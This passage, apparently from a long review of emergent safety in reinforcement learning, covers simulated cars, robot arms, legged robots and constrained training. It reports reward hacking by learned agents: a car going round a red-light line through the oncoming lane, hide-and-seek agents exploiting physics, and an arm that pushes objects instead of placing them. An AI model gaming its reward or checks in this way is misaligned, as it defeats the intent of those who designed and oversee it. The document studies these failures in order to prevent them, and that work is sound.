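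The cars treated pedestrians less consistently. The policy received no reward for letting them cross, and it could recognise them only as small, slow objects. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 per cent. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove across in front in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count the first two outcomes as yielding, for a total of 85 per cent, though a pedestrian might not feel that a car passing just behind them had yielded. The car probably yielded more often to walking pedestrians because they were about to be in its way, while a waiting pedestrian would be in its way only if they stepped out.

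The policy did better at turning from the correct lane. It started in the wrong lane in 128 scenes and failed to change lanes before the turn in only one, although before left turns it often changed lanes only in the last 1 to 3 seconds. This rule may have come from the map, since the training waypoints followed legal connections between lanes and a car had to pass within 1 to 3 metres of each waypoint to collect its reward.

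On the CARLA benchmark, the same policy committed many stop-sign violations, and Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 of them. In 62 per cent, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14 per cent were dangerous, because the car failed to stop when it should have.

These results don't necessarily carry over to Gigaflow. The Tartu policy is about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had 57 years of driving experience instead of 9,500. It scored only 17 to 29 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99, although it hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely. Gigaflow also committed almost no stop-sign violations there, which would make sense if its reward did penalise them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not publish a test of who yields to whom, so Gigaflow's policy may or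 may not have learned priority.

### The way round the red light

The Tartu reward covered stopping at red lights but not yielding, yet red-light violations were the policy's most common offence on CARLA. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of these violations and found that about 84 per cent arose because the two simulators define a violation differently. Their simulator penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that crossed the line legally but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

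The other 16 per cent, or about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the line doesn't extend into the oncoming lane. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

The reward also includes a penalty for driving against the traffic, which should discourage this manoeuvre. With the weights at their maximum, as in these tests, the penalty is about 0.025 for each tenth of a second the car faces the wrong way. Going round the red line by spending two seconds in the oncoming lane would therefore incur a penalty of 0.5, compared with 1 for crossing the line. Going round can also earn more reward than waiting if the car reaches enough waypoints sooner.

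Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane the car came from. They were puzzled that Gigaflow's cars rarely ran red lights, since as far as they know Gigaflow models red lights in nearly the same way as their own system. Its longer training, larger network or different weights could explain this, but nobody has tested which.

Sisask and colleagues suggest that their policy's behaviour could be improved by training larger models for longer, or by writing the traffic code into the reward instead of waiting for it to emerge. For example, the reward could penalise a car that passes a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Some rules are hard to write as a reward, though. They have not found a general way to calculate whether a car yielded at a stop line. A car that slows down may be yielding or preparing to turn. For rules like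 this, they propose combining self-play with recordings of human drivers.

### Safe among copies of itself

A car's safety in the Tartu simulator also depended on its neighbours' collision penalties. Each car's collision weight was drawn at random between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of the cars had a weight below 0.1. About 19 per cent of random pairs would include at least one of these low-weight cars, but 49 per cent of collisions involved one. When one car had such a low weight, the other car's weight made little difference.

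The reverse problem arises when a car has trained only with cooperative cars. In CARLA, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to overtake while another vehicle was approaching. Both braked in time, but then neither moved, because CARLA's scripted driver did nothing to clear the way.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues measured this dependence in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (May 2026). They trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps and placed each one among different kinds of drivers. One was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that follows the lane and keeps a gap to the car ahead. Another was SMART, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers. In a third test, the other cars replayed recorded human trips without reacting to anything. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which a policy trained with a simple reward caused a collision. The busy scenes are 1,000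 Waymo recordings chosen for their many interactions.

| Other cars | Busy scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Replayed human trips | 21.2% | 9.5% |

The replayed cars make the test harsh, because they keep driving even when a human would have braked. But a rule-based planner called PDM caused collisions in only 3.1 per cent of the same busy scenes. Part of PDM's safety came from being very cautious and not getting far. It reached its goal in 21 per cent of those scenes, compared with 64 per cent for the self-play policy.

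The simple reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a policy with a complex reward modelled on Gigaflow's, which adds terms for comfort, lane position and direction, and raises the collision weight from 0.5 to 3. That policy also rarely collided with its own copies, but the gap between its results in self-play and with IDM was even wider than under the simple reward. With both rewards, more training didn't steadily reduce collisions with IDM. The cars almost never collided in self-play, so they had little left to learn from one another.

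Distelzweig and colleagues describe Gigaflow's random weights as a compelling solution that requires a lot of computation, but the method barely helped in their own test. After the same 100 billion training steps, a policy trained with random weights and set to its normal driving style caused collisions with IDM in 3.7 per cent of busy scenes, compared with 4.0 per cent for the simple reward. Gigaflow trained for ten times as many steps and included the inattentive and erratic drivers. Either difference could explain why it coped better with unfamiliar traffic.

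Distelzweig and colleagues got a larger improvement by letting PDM drive and switching to the learned policy only when PDM couldn't find a safe way forward. This cut collisions in the busy scenes to 0.8 per cent with IDM and 11.5 per cent with the replayed trips.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch with a small amount of human data. Their reward is very short, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first train a network, called the *anchor*, to imitate recorded human driving. Then they train a new policy by self-play and penalise it for choosing actions that differ from the anchor's:

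$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$. The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. In the second, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the new policy and $o$ is what a car observes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far apart the action probabilities of $\tau$ and $\pi_\theta$ are, and is zero when they match. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075.

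In scenes where the surrounding cars replayed human trips, an anchor trained by imitation on 30 minutes of data reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road only 37 per cent of the time. The self-play policy trained with that anchor did so in 97 per cent of scenes, so it learned much more than imitation alone provided.

Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount of human driving and the number of maps used in self-play. Each map comes from a nine-second Waymo recording and supplies the roads, starting positions and goals, but not how people drove. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the policy caused a collision while driving among replayed human trips in 200 busy scenes it had not trained on.

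| Maps in self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% | – |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% | – |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% | – |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.1% |

Training on more maps reduced collisions the most. Without any human driving data, increasing the number of maps from 10 to 10,000 cut the collision rate by a factor of eleven, but increasing it to 50,000 brought no further gain. Adding human driving data then roughly halved the remaining rate, though data beyond 30 minutes had no consistent effect.

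The benefit was less consistent when IDM controlled the other cars. With 50,000 maps, the rate was 3.8 per cent without human driving, 2.8 per cent with 30 minutes of it, 3.6 per cent with 3 hours and 2.2 per cent with 30 hours.

Even the policy trained without human data did much better here than the policy that caused collisions in 21.2 per cent of Distelzweig and colleagues' busy scenes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two teams chose their scenes differently and used different rules for assigning fault.

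In 10,000 ordinary scenes, 30 minutes of human driving cut the policy's at-fault collision rate from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent, but its rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. The share of scenes completed without either kind of failure therefore barely changed, from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent. Hitting another road user is usually worse than clipping the edge of the road, so this is still an improvement, but the increase in road departures offsets part of it.

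The human data mainly made the cars rush less. On average, they took 38 steps (3.8 seconds) to finish an episode without it and 64 with it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. By reasoning similar to that behind Knox and colleagues' indifference points, rushing would still give a higher expected return even if it added a collision on one trip in ten. Human drivers are willing to arrive a few seconds later, and anchoring the policy to their data makes it somewhat more patient.

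In the videos that Cornelisse and colleagues published, the anchored cars keep longer gaps, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions. Their crashes are also milder. The unanchored policy caused 213 collisions in the ordinary scenes, and 23 per cent of them (about 50) changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, roughly the point at which the risk of serious injury rises sharply. The anchored policy caused 62 collisions, of which 2 per cent (one crash) exceeded that threshold.

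No reward term measures yielding in these cars, but the anchor was trained on people who yield, much as RING learned clearance from its expert planners. Yielding is therefore not emergent in the same way as in Gigaflow. Self-play still contributed something that the recordings could not. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among replayed human trips, without self-play. Those policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with the replayed cars, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when they drove among their own copies, which react.

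A larger reference model can make the driving more lifelike. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a large pretrained model of human traffic instead of a small imitation network, and rewarded each car for actions to which the model gave a high probability. On a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings, this raised the realism score from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. The reference model itself scored 0.766. The average error of the cars' closest match to the recorded human paths fell from 12.7 metres to 4.1. With the reference model, removing the reward for reaching the goal did not make the policy worse.

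## How does emergent safety fail?

Cars that trained only among copies of themselves collided far more often among unfamiliar drivers, although their reward had not changed. When no reward term measures contact, a robot learns to avoid it only if contact reduces its return in some other way, and only in the situations it trains on. This learned avoidance can fail for several reasons, some of which can also make a hand-written contact penalty fail.

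### Harm that costs the robot nothing

In the pillar example, the robot takes the detour because the pillar would stall it for five steps. Other objects would stall it less. The table keeps the reward of 10 for the goal and the loss of 0.1 per step, and changes only what stands on the direct path, so the detour returns 8.8 in every row.

| Object on the direct path | Delay after contact | Return of the direct path | Best policy |
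|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete pillar | 5 steps | 8.5 | Go round it |
| Light chair | 1 step | 8.9 | Push it aside |
| Glass vase | None | 9.0 | Knock it over |

The robot goes around the object it could hardly damage but breaks the vase, because fragile things are often light and give way. A better learning algorithm would not help, since knocking over the vase is the best policy under this reward. Damage counts against a policy only if the designer includes it in the reward. The same is true of harm to another robot, such as the racing drone that its rival forced into a gate.

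In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated UR3e, a small industrial arm, to take an object from a person's open palm. They modelled the palm as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram. One version of the reward covered only reaching. The arm lost reward in proportion to its distance from the hand and received 500 on contact. In 52 per cent of runs with this reward, the arm pressed on the hand with more than 50 newtons, which the researchers treat as the threshold for discomfort.

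They then added a force term, which works out as $50 - F$ for a contact force of $F$ newtons. An 80-newton blow scored 70 points less than a 10-newton touch, a small difference next to the 500 points for contact. Even so, the share of runs over the limit fell to 13 per cent, and the arm took no longer to finish. The arm could have been as quick with less force from the start, but the first reward did not take force into account.

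Doubling the weight of the force term made the arm overly cautious. Adding terms for abrupt movements and for step size near the hand, while keeping the doubled weight, fixed this, and the share of runs over the limit dropped to 0.2 per cent.

### When the simulator allows what the world forbids

A robot can learn to avoid walls from stalling against them only if it also stalls in the simulator. Habitat's default setting removed the stall by letting the robot slide along the wall. Designers could look up that setting, but sometimes they don't know what their simulator allows.

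In the best-known case, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. No term rewarded using objects. The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, the seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place far away.

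The researchers expected the progress to end there. But after about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, move onto a box and ride it to the fort. The simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and move it along with itself. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies that emerged.

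*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes two more exploits from the same project. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders later found that they could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle and force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. No reward term protected the walls, so they worked as obstacles only where the physics engine made them solid.

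A physical robot's motors may not behave as the simulator assumes. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) trained controllers for a robotic fish in a simple fluid simulator. A policy that commanded the motor directly chose a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The paper argues that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The researchers therefore let the policy choose only a few parameters of a swimming motion, which kept the fish near the movements that the simulator modelled accurately. They never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish, so they could not confirm how it would have failed.

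Such errors are harder to find when the simulator is a neural network. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, who trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent was supposed to dodge fireballs, but it found ways of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from firing or made a fireball disappear as it formed. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game.

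Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies for the four-legged ANYmal D inside learned simulators and tested them in a conventional physics model. In one comparison, the policies fell in all 80 test episodes, while the learned simulator predicted falls at most 0.2 per cent of the time. This may be partly because the training data, 200 seconds of recorded walking, contained no falls. During training, a fall counts only if a network predicts it, so a rule that ends the episode at a fall may hardly ever be triggered.

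Some of Singh's failed policies stood still, so they may not have exploited the simulator as the Doom agent did. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator that had produced good walking policies. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh built the physics model by hand and ran nothing on a real robot, so these results concern transfer between two simulations.

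### Avoidance that worked for another reason

A robot can also learn something that only looks like obstacle avoidance. Suppose the pillar always stands slightly to the right of the direct path during training. A policy that steers away from the pillar and a policy that always swings left take the same 12-step detour, so both earn a return of 8.8. If somebody then moves the pillar to the left, the second policy drives into it.

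Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in video games. *Goal misgeneralisation* means that a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them in pursuit of the wrong goal. In a *capability failure*, the policy stops doing anything sensible. To separate the two formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded run $\tau$. One gives its probability if the policy is pursuing some reward function, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and the other its probability if nothing has optimised the policy, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the true reward is low in the new setting and, on average,

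$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In one experiment, an agent had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although the training reward had not distinguished between colour and shape.

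More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents in simple grid worlds could still learn the wrong goal from randomised levels. It also proved that this can happen whenever training only approximately maximises the average return.

In the pillar example, suppose the pillar stands on the left in one training room in 1,000. The policy that always swings left loses 0.5 there because it stalls for five steps. Correcting the fault would raise the average return by only 0.0005, so training may never fix it. The paper proposes instead minimising the largest *regret*, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return in a given setting. The regret in that room is 0.5, however rare the room is. Existing regret-based methods were more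 robust in the grid worlds, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

A collision penalty would not solve this problem by itself. If the pillar never moves during training, neither policy touches it, so neither is penalised. Hand-designed rewards therefore have the same weakness.

On physical robots, a success rate alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. In *DEXTERA* (2026), a policy that closed a laptop in 96 per cent of simulated attempts succeeded in only 30 per cent on the physical robot. That looks like a capability failure, since the task was the same and the robot often couldn't do it. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio's racing drones, which couldn't detect obstacles, have a weakness closer to goal misgeneralisation. If somebody moved an obstacle into its path, a drone would presumably fly the same route just as skilfully and hit it.

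A robot can also unlearn emergent avoidance if it keeps learning after deployment. A policy that is no longer being trained may go on steering round objects even where contact no longer slows the robot down. If training continues in those conditions, detours lower the return, so the robot can learn to stop making them.

### Hawks and doves

Two robots can also learn to avoid each other in a way that leaves one of them to do all the avoiding. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid without colliding. The agents' paths met head-on in one layout and at right angles in the other. One agent learned to go straight to its goal, and the other learned to step aside or wait, although the researchers had expected them to share the avoiding because their starting positions were symmetrical. The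 agent that went straight was the one that happened to find its goal first during training.

The title refers to a model of animal conflict in which aggressive "hawks" compete with "doves" that back down. Let $r_s$ be the return for going straight while the other agent gives way, $r_a$ the return for giving way, and $r_d$ the return after a collision. Then

$$r_s > r_a > r_d$$

As with the two cars at the junction, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the unequal arrangement is stable.

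The avoidance itself is not emergent, because the reward includes a large penalty for colliding and a collision also ends the episode. The other terms are a reward for reaching the far side, a small penalty for each step and a large one for leaving the grid on the wrong side. No term specifies who should give way, so the unequal roles did emerge. A larger collision penalty would not make the roles fairer, because it lowers $r_d$, which is already the worst payoff.

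The cars in the Tartu simulator shared one policy, so any of them might yield depending on the situation. Reddi and Vinnicombe's agents each had their own network and learned only their own role. Two agents that had learned to go straight in separate training runs might well collide if they met. Reddi and Vinnicombe did not test this, but Geles and colleagues' drones had much the same problem when they raced copies of themselves instead of their training partners.

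### Shortcuts to a completed task

Many recent robot policies start as *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first learn to imitate demonstrations, which can pass on careful habits that nobody wrote into a reward. Some developers then tune them with reinforcement learning that rewards only success. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), for example, an attempt to open a drawer earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise.

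*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of tuning can replace the demonstrated technique. In one simulated task, a robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, moving it and putting it down, but after reinforcement learning the robot pushed the can into place. Its success rate rose from 28.1 to 61.2 per cent. The paper calls the pushing technique a "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut, and reports that it also appeared when the robot had to place one object beside another.

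Their learning algorithm explains how this can happen. It compares attempts at the same task in groups of eight and gives attempt $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A positive score makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future. If four of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1 and each failure −1. A careful lift and a push that scrapes the can across the table both score +1, while a careful lift that slips scores −1. If pushing succeeds more often than lifting, the robot learns to push, regardless of how much force it uses.

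Li and colleagues also left out a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy, which many such algorithms include, partly because it could limit exploration. Cornelisse and colleagues used a similar penalty to keep their simulated cars close to human driving. Without such a penalty, a careful habit learned from the demonstrations is likely to last only if it also helps the robot succeed.

Pushing a can is not dangerous in itself, and Li and colleagues welcome it as a more efficient solution. But the reward leaves out the force on the can and the table, and any contact with other objects, so it would be the same if the can were full of hot soup or if the arm knocked something else over on the way. The researchers also ran tuned policies on physical arms, where average success rose from 17.5 to 38.5 per cent, but those tests used other tasks and don't show how pushing the can would work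 on a real table.

A person can also judge whether the robot succeeded. In *RL Token* (2026), a human supervisor labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The supervisor could mark a rough attempt as a failure, and the reward would then measure care. However, a single label at the end doesn't identify which movement was too rough.

Other developers add safety terms. *SLAC* (2025) prepares a policy in simulation before the robot learns on real hardware. It penalises large actions, abrupt changes, collisions and excessive force, because its main objective gives the robot "no notion of safety". The same four penalties worked for all its real-robot tasks, so a designer may not need new penalties for each task.

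### Testing for safety that the reward doesn't measure

These failures may not show up in the training curve. Baker and colleagues note that a team's reward did not always change when the team discovered a new skill. They tracked the agents' strategies by recording how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. Even then, box surfing appeared only as a slight increase in box movement. An indirect score can also look good for the wrong reason, as with the stuck wheeled robot whose every action counted as reversible.

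Success rates can also include tasks that a robot completed unsafely. *SafeStage* (2026) tested several robot policies that follow written instructions, and checked for hazards before, during and after each task. The policies completed 33.74 per cent of their attempts but only 9.84 per cent safely, so about 71 per cent of the successes broke a safety requirement. Adding a general reminder about safety to the instruction reduced that share by less than one percentage point. These figures do not show whether reinforcement learning made the policies less safe.

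Evaluators therefore need to measure contact and damage directly. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, built a tool that gives every simulated object, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100. At each step, mechanical damage reduces it by

$$d = \Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\; 0)$$

$F_{\parallel}$ is the contact force along the direction in which the object accelerates, as in a knock, and $F_{\perp}$ is the rest of the contact force, as in a squeeze. $E$ is the load the object can take without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage builds up above that load. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, $E$ is 20 and $\Lambda$ is 2, squeezing a cup with 30 newtons takes off 20 points per step, while 15 newtons does no damage however long it lasts. The tool can also track heat and spilled liquid in one of its two simulators.

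Somebody still has to choose these numbers for each kind of object, so even a designer who leaves damage out of the reward has to define it in order to test the robot. The designer can then use the same measure in training. On one of Balaji and colleagues' tasks, a reward that included damage raised the rate of safe success from 20 to 100 per cent.

The measurements also have to come from the trained policy. If its grip in simulation depends on fingers passing through an object's surface, that grip won't work on a real object. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, describes a method that checks how far the fingers sink into an object in the reference motion, but doesn't check again after a policy has learned to follow that motion. Another method's paper reports 94.6 per cent grasp success and acknowledges that it omits such measurements.

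Counting collisions is not enough to assess safety, because a robot can complete every run without contact and still barely clear the obstacles. Hao's arms showed this when the pillars were made larger. An evaluator who records the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle in each run would notice a thin margin before a collision happened.

Other failures appear only when the evaluator changes the scene. Moving the pillar to the other side would expose a policy that always swings left. Replacing a robot's usual partners with unfamiliar ones would show whether it had learned to avoid others in general. Changing one cue at a time, as Sisask and colleagues did when they hid the stop lines, also shows what the policy was responding to.

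Researchers can find out where a behaviour came from by removing a rule and training again. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra's team did this with a simulated humanoid. Its episodes normally end when its torso drops too low. Without that rule, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to glide on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The algorithm was searching for unusual gaits, so ordinary training might not have found this one. Still, the result shows that the termination rule had been excluding a workable alternative to walking.

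The simulator needs its own tests beyond prediction accuracy. In Singh's experiments, a policy that already walked well was run in each simulator. The results gave a good ranking of how well the simulators trained new policies, although this was a secondary finding.

Tests on physical robots are the most direct, but they are slow. Mulkana and colleagues measured the force in 360 handovers with 12 people, using their full reward and a separate limit on the arm's speed. The force always stayed below 10 newtons. When an event doesn't occur in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. After 360 trials, the force could therefore still reach 10 newtons in up to about one handover in 120. The uncertainty is larger than this because repeated trials with the same people and arm aren't fully independent.

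## Can safety be set as a constraint and the rest left to emerge?

To test a robot for safety, a designer must decide which contacts count as harmful and how many are acceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning uses the same decisions in training. The reward covers the task, a separate *cost* measures the harm, and the designer sets a limit on it. The robot's route, gait and other habits can then emerge from the task reward, as long as the cost stays within the limit.

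Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected sum of costs over an episode, and $d$ is the limit. A designer can use several costs, each with its own limit.

In the pillar example, suppose a scrape has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.1 per episode, and scraping takes no extra time. The direct path returns 9.0 and the detour 8.8. The best policy within the limit takes the direct path in one episode out of ten and the detour in the other nine, for an average return of 8.82.

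### A penalty that adjusts itself

Many algorithms turn this back into an ordinary reward problem with a collision penalty, but they adjust the penalty's weight during training. That weight is the *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$. The policy learns to maximise $J-\lambda(J_C-d)$, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

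The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.05, and the robot finds the best policy for each new value of $\lambda$. At first it scrapes the pillar in every episode, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.045 per round. After five rounds $\lambda$ reaches 0.225, which is more than the 0.2 that the detour loses, and the robot switches to the detour. It no longer scrapes the pillar, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.005 per round until it drops below 0.2. The robot then scrapes the pillar for one round, and $\lambda$ rises back above 0.2. From then on, the robot scrapes in one round out of ten. The average over training meets the limit exactly, but the policy from any single round either always scrapes or never does.

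The multiplier keeps rising until the robot takes the detour, so the designer no longer has to work out the penalty of 0.2 or retune it when the discount factor changes.

The swings are a known weakness of the method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop that regulates the cost, and uses a controller from engineering to update the multiplier. This reduced the swings, though only in simulation.

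In theory, the multiplier should vary with the robot's situation, because some states are more dangerous than others. *EigenSafe* (2025) used one multiplier for all states and found that it grew large enough to enforce the constraint. But the right size depends heavily on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest value that kept the average return above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

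### What a limit on the average allows

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many episodes, so it permits individual collisions. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode. Over 100 episodes, the robot could have one collision in each of ten episodes, or ten collisions in a single episode. The average is the same, but 10 per cent of episodes include a collision in the first case and 1 per cent in the second.

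*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is essentially the discounted probability of failure. This holds if a failure can happen only once per episode.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, directly limit the probability that an episode is unsafe. Their constraint can require, for example, that at least 99 per cent of episodes contain no collision. At each update, their algorithm takes the policy change that reward alone would produce and finds the closest change that should also satisfy the constraint. They prove that if the initial policy is safe, any constraint violation during training will, with high probability, stay below a bound. The bound shrinks as the robot collects more episodes per update,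 but the number of episodes required grows with the number of parameters in the policy, which is large for a neural network.

Mestres and colleagues ran policies trained this way on a Unitree G1 humanoid and on a Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet all the proof's assumptions, so the flights show that the method is practical but don't confirm the guarantee.

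Phrases such as "safe with high probability" can be misleading in this field. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability is the chance that every policy chosen during training keeps its *expected* cost below the limit. Any single run can still exceed that limit.

A stricter option is to limit the cost at every step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) explains that a robot then can't offset an excessive cost at one step with a lower cost at another. Such limits are hard to learn, and designers often enforce them with separate software that checks each action.

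### Three rewards and eleven constraints

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to shorten the long reward tables common for legged robots. They kept three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turned the rest into eleven constraints. The table gives the limits for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and its results in simulation.

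| What the constraint measures | Limit | Raibo's result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles outside the allowed range | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Joint speeds outside the allowed range | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Joint torques outside the allowed range | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Contact by any part except the feet | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Body too low or too tilted | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Feet out of time with the planned gait | 25% | 16% |
| Body motion in directions not commanded | 0.35 | 0.32 |
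| Speed of feet on the ground | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Foot clearance during a step | at least 7 cm | 11 cm |
| Height of the highest foot | at most 11 cm | 9 cm |
| Difference between left and right | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The percentages are limits on probability. The policy acts 100 times a second, so a limit of 2.5 per cent allows unwanted contact in 2.5 steps per second on average. A limit of zero would be more natural for collisions, but Kim and colleagues found it hard to satisfy with a policy that acts partly at random, so they chose a small value.

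They enforced the limits with a *logarithmic barrier*, which adds a term to the objective for each constraint:

$$J(\pi)+\sum_{k}\frac{\log\big(d_k-J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)}{t}$$

The logarithm falls toward negative infinity as a cost $J_{C_k}$ approaches its limit $d_k$, lowering the objective at a rate of $1/\big(t\,(d_k-J_{C_k})\big)$ per unit of cost. At the setting used, $t=100$, that rate is 0.01 when the cost is 1 below the limit and 1 when it is 0.01 below. The barrier therefore acts like a multiplier that depends on the remaining margin. An untrained robot violates some limits, which would make the logarithm undefined, so the algorithm temporarily sets each violated limit just above the current cost and tightens it as the robot improves.

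The researchers trained six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They retuned only the reward weight for torque, but they adjusted several constraints, including foot clearance, to suit each robot's size. They set Atlas's hip range by watching videos of it walking. These settings are in degrees and centimetres, so an engineer can choose them more directly than a reward weight.

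A comparison with a conventional twelve-term reward supports this. Both versions were tuned for Raibo and then used to train ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands about as well as Raibo when trained with constraints, but much worse when trained with the conventional reward. On Raibo, the conventional reward had produced more accurate tracking, but a different formula for the velocity reward removed most of the difference.

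Kim and colleagues also describe tuning a simple simulated robot to avoid body contact, slipping and an incorrect gait. This took three rounds of training with constraints and nine with reward weights, partly because a weight large enough to stop the slipping also made the robot worse at walking. The researchers did the tuning themselves, so this is more an illustration than a controlled test.

Raibo and the smaller Mini-cheetah then walked outdoors and indoors over stairs, slippery hills, loose planks and piles of leaves, without further training. Raibo ran on grass at 2 m/s and climbed slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 m/s. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data, its joint angles, speeds and torques exceeded their limits 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the time respectively, below the allowed 2.5 per cent. The sensors could not directly measure the other constrained quantities, including unwanted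 body contact, so the outdoor data doesn't show whether the robot stayed within its collision limit.

The designers left little of the robots' style to emerge. They used a constraint to set when each foot should touch the ground, so they chose the trot just as much as they would have with a reward term. By contrast, Fu and colleagues' robots learned their gaits from a speed reward and an energy penalty.

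### Losing future reward

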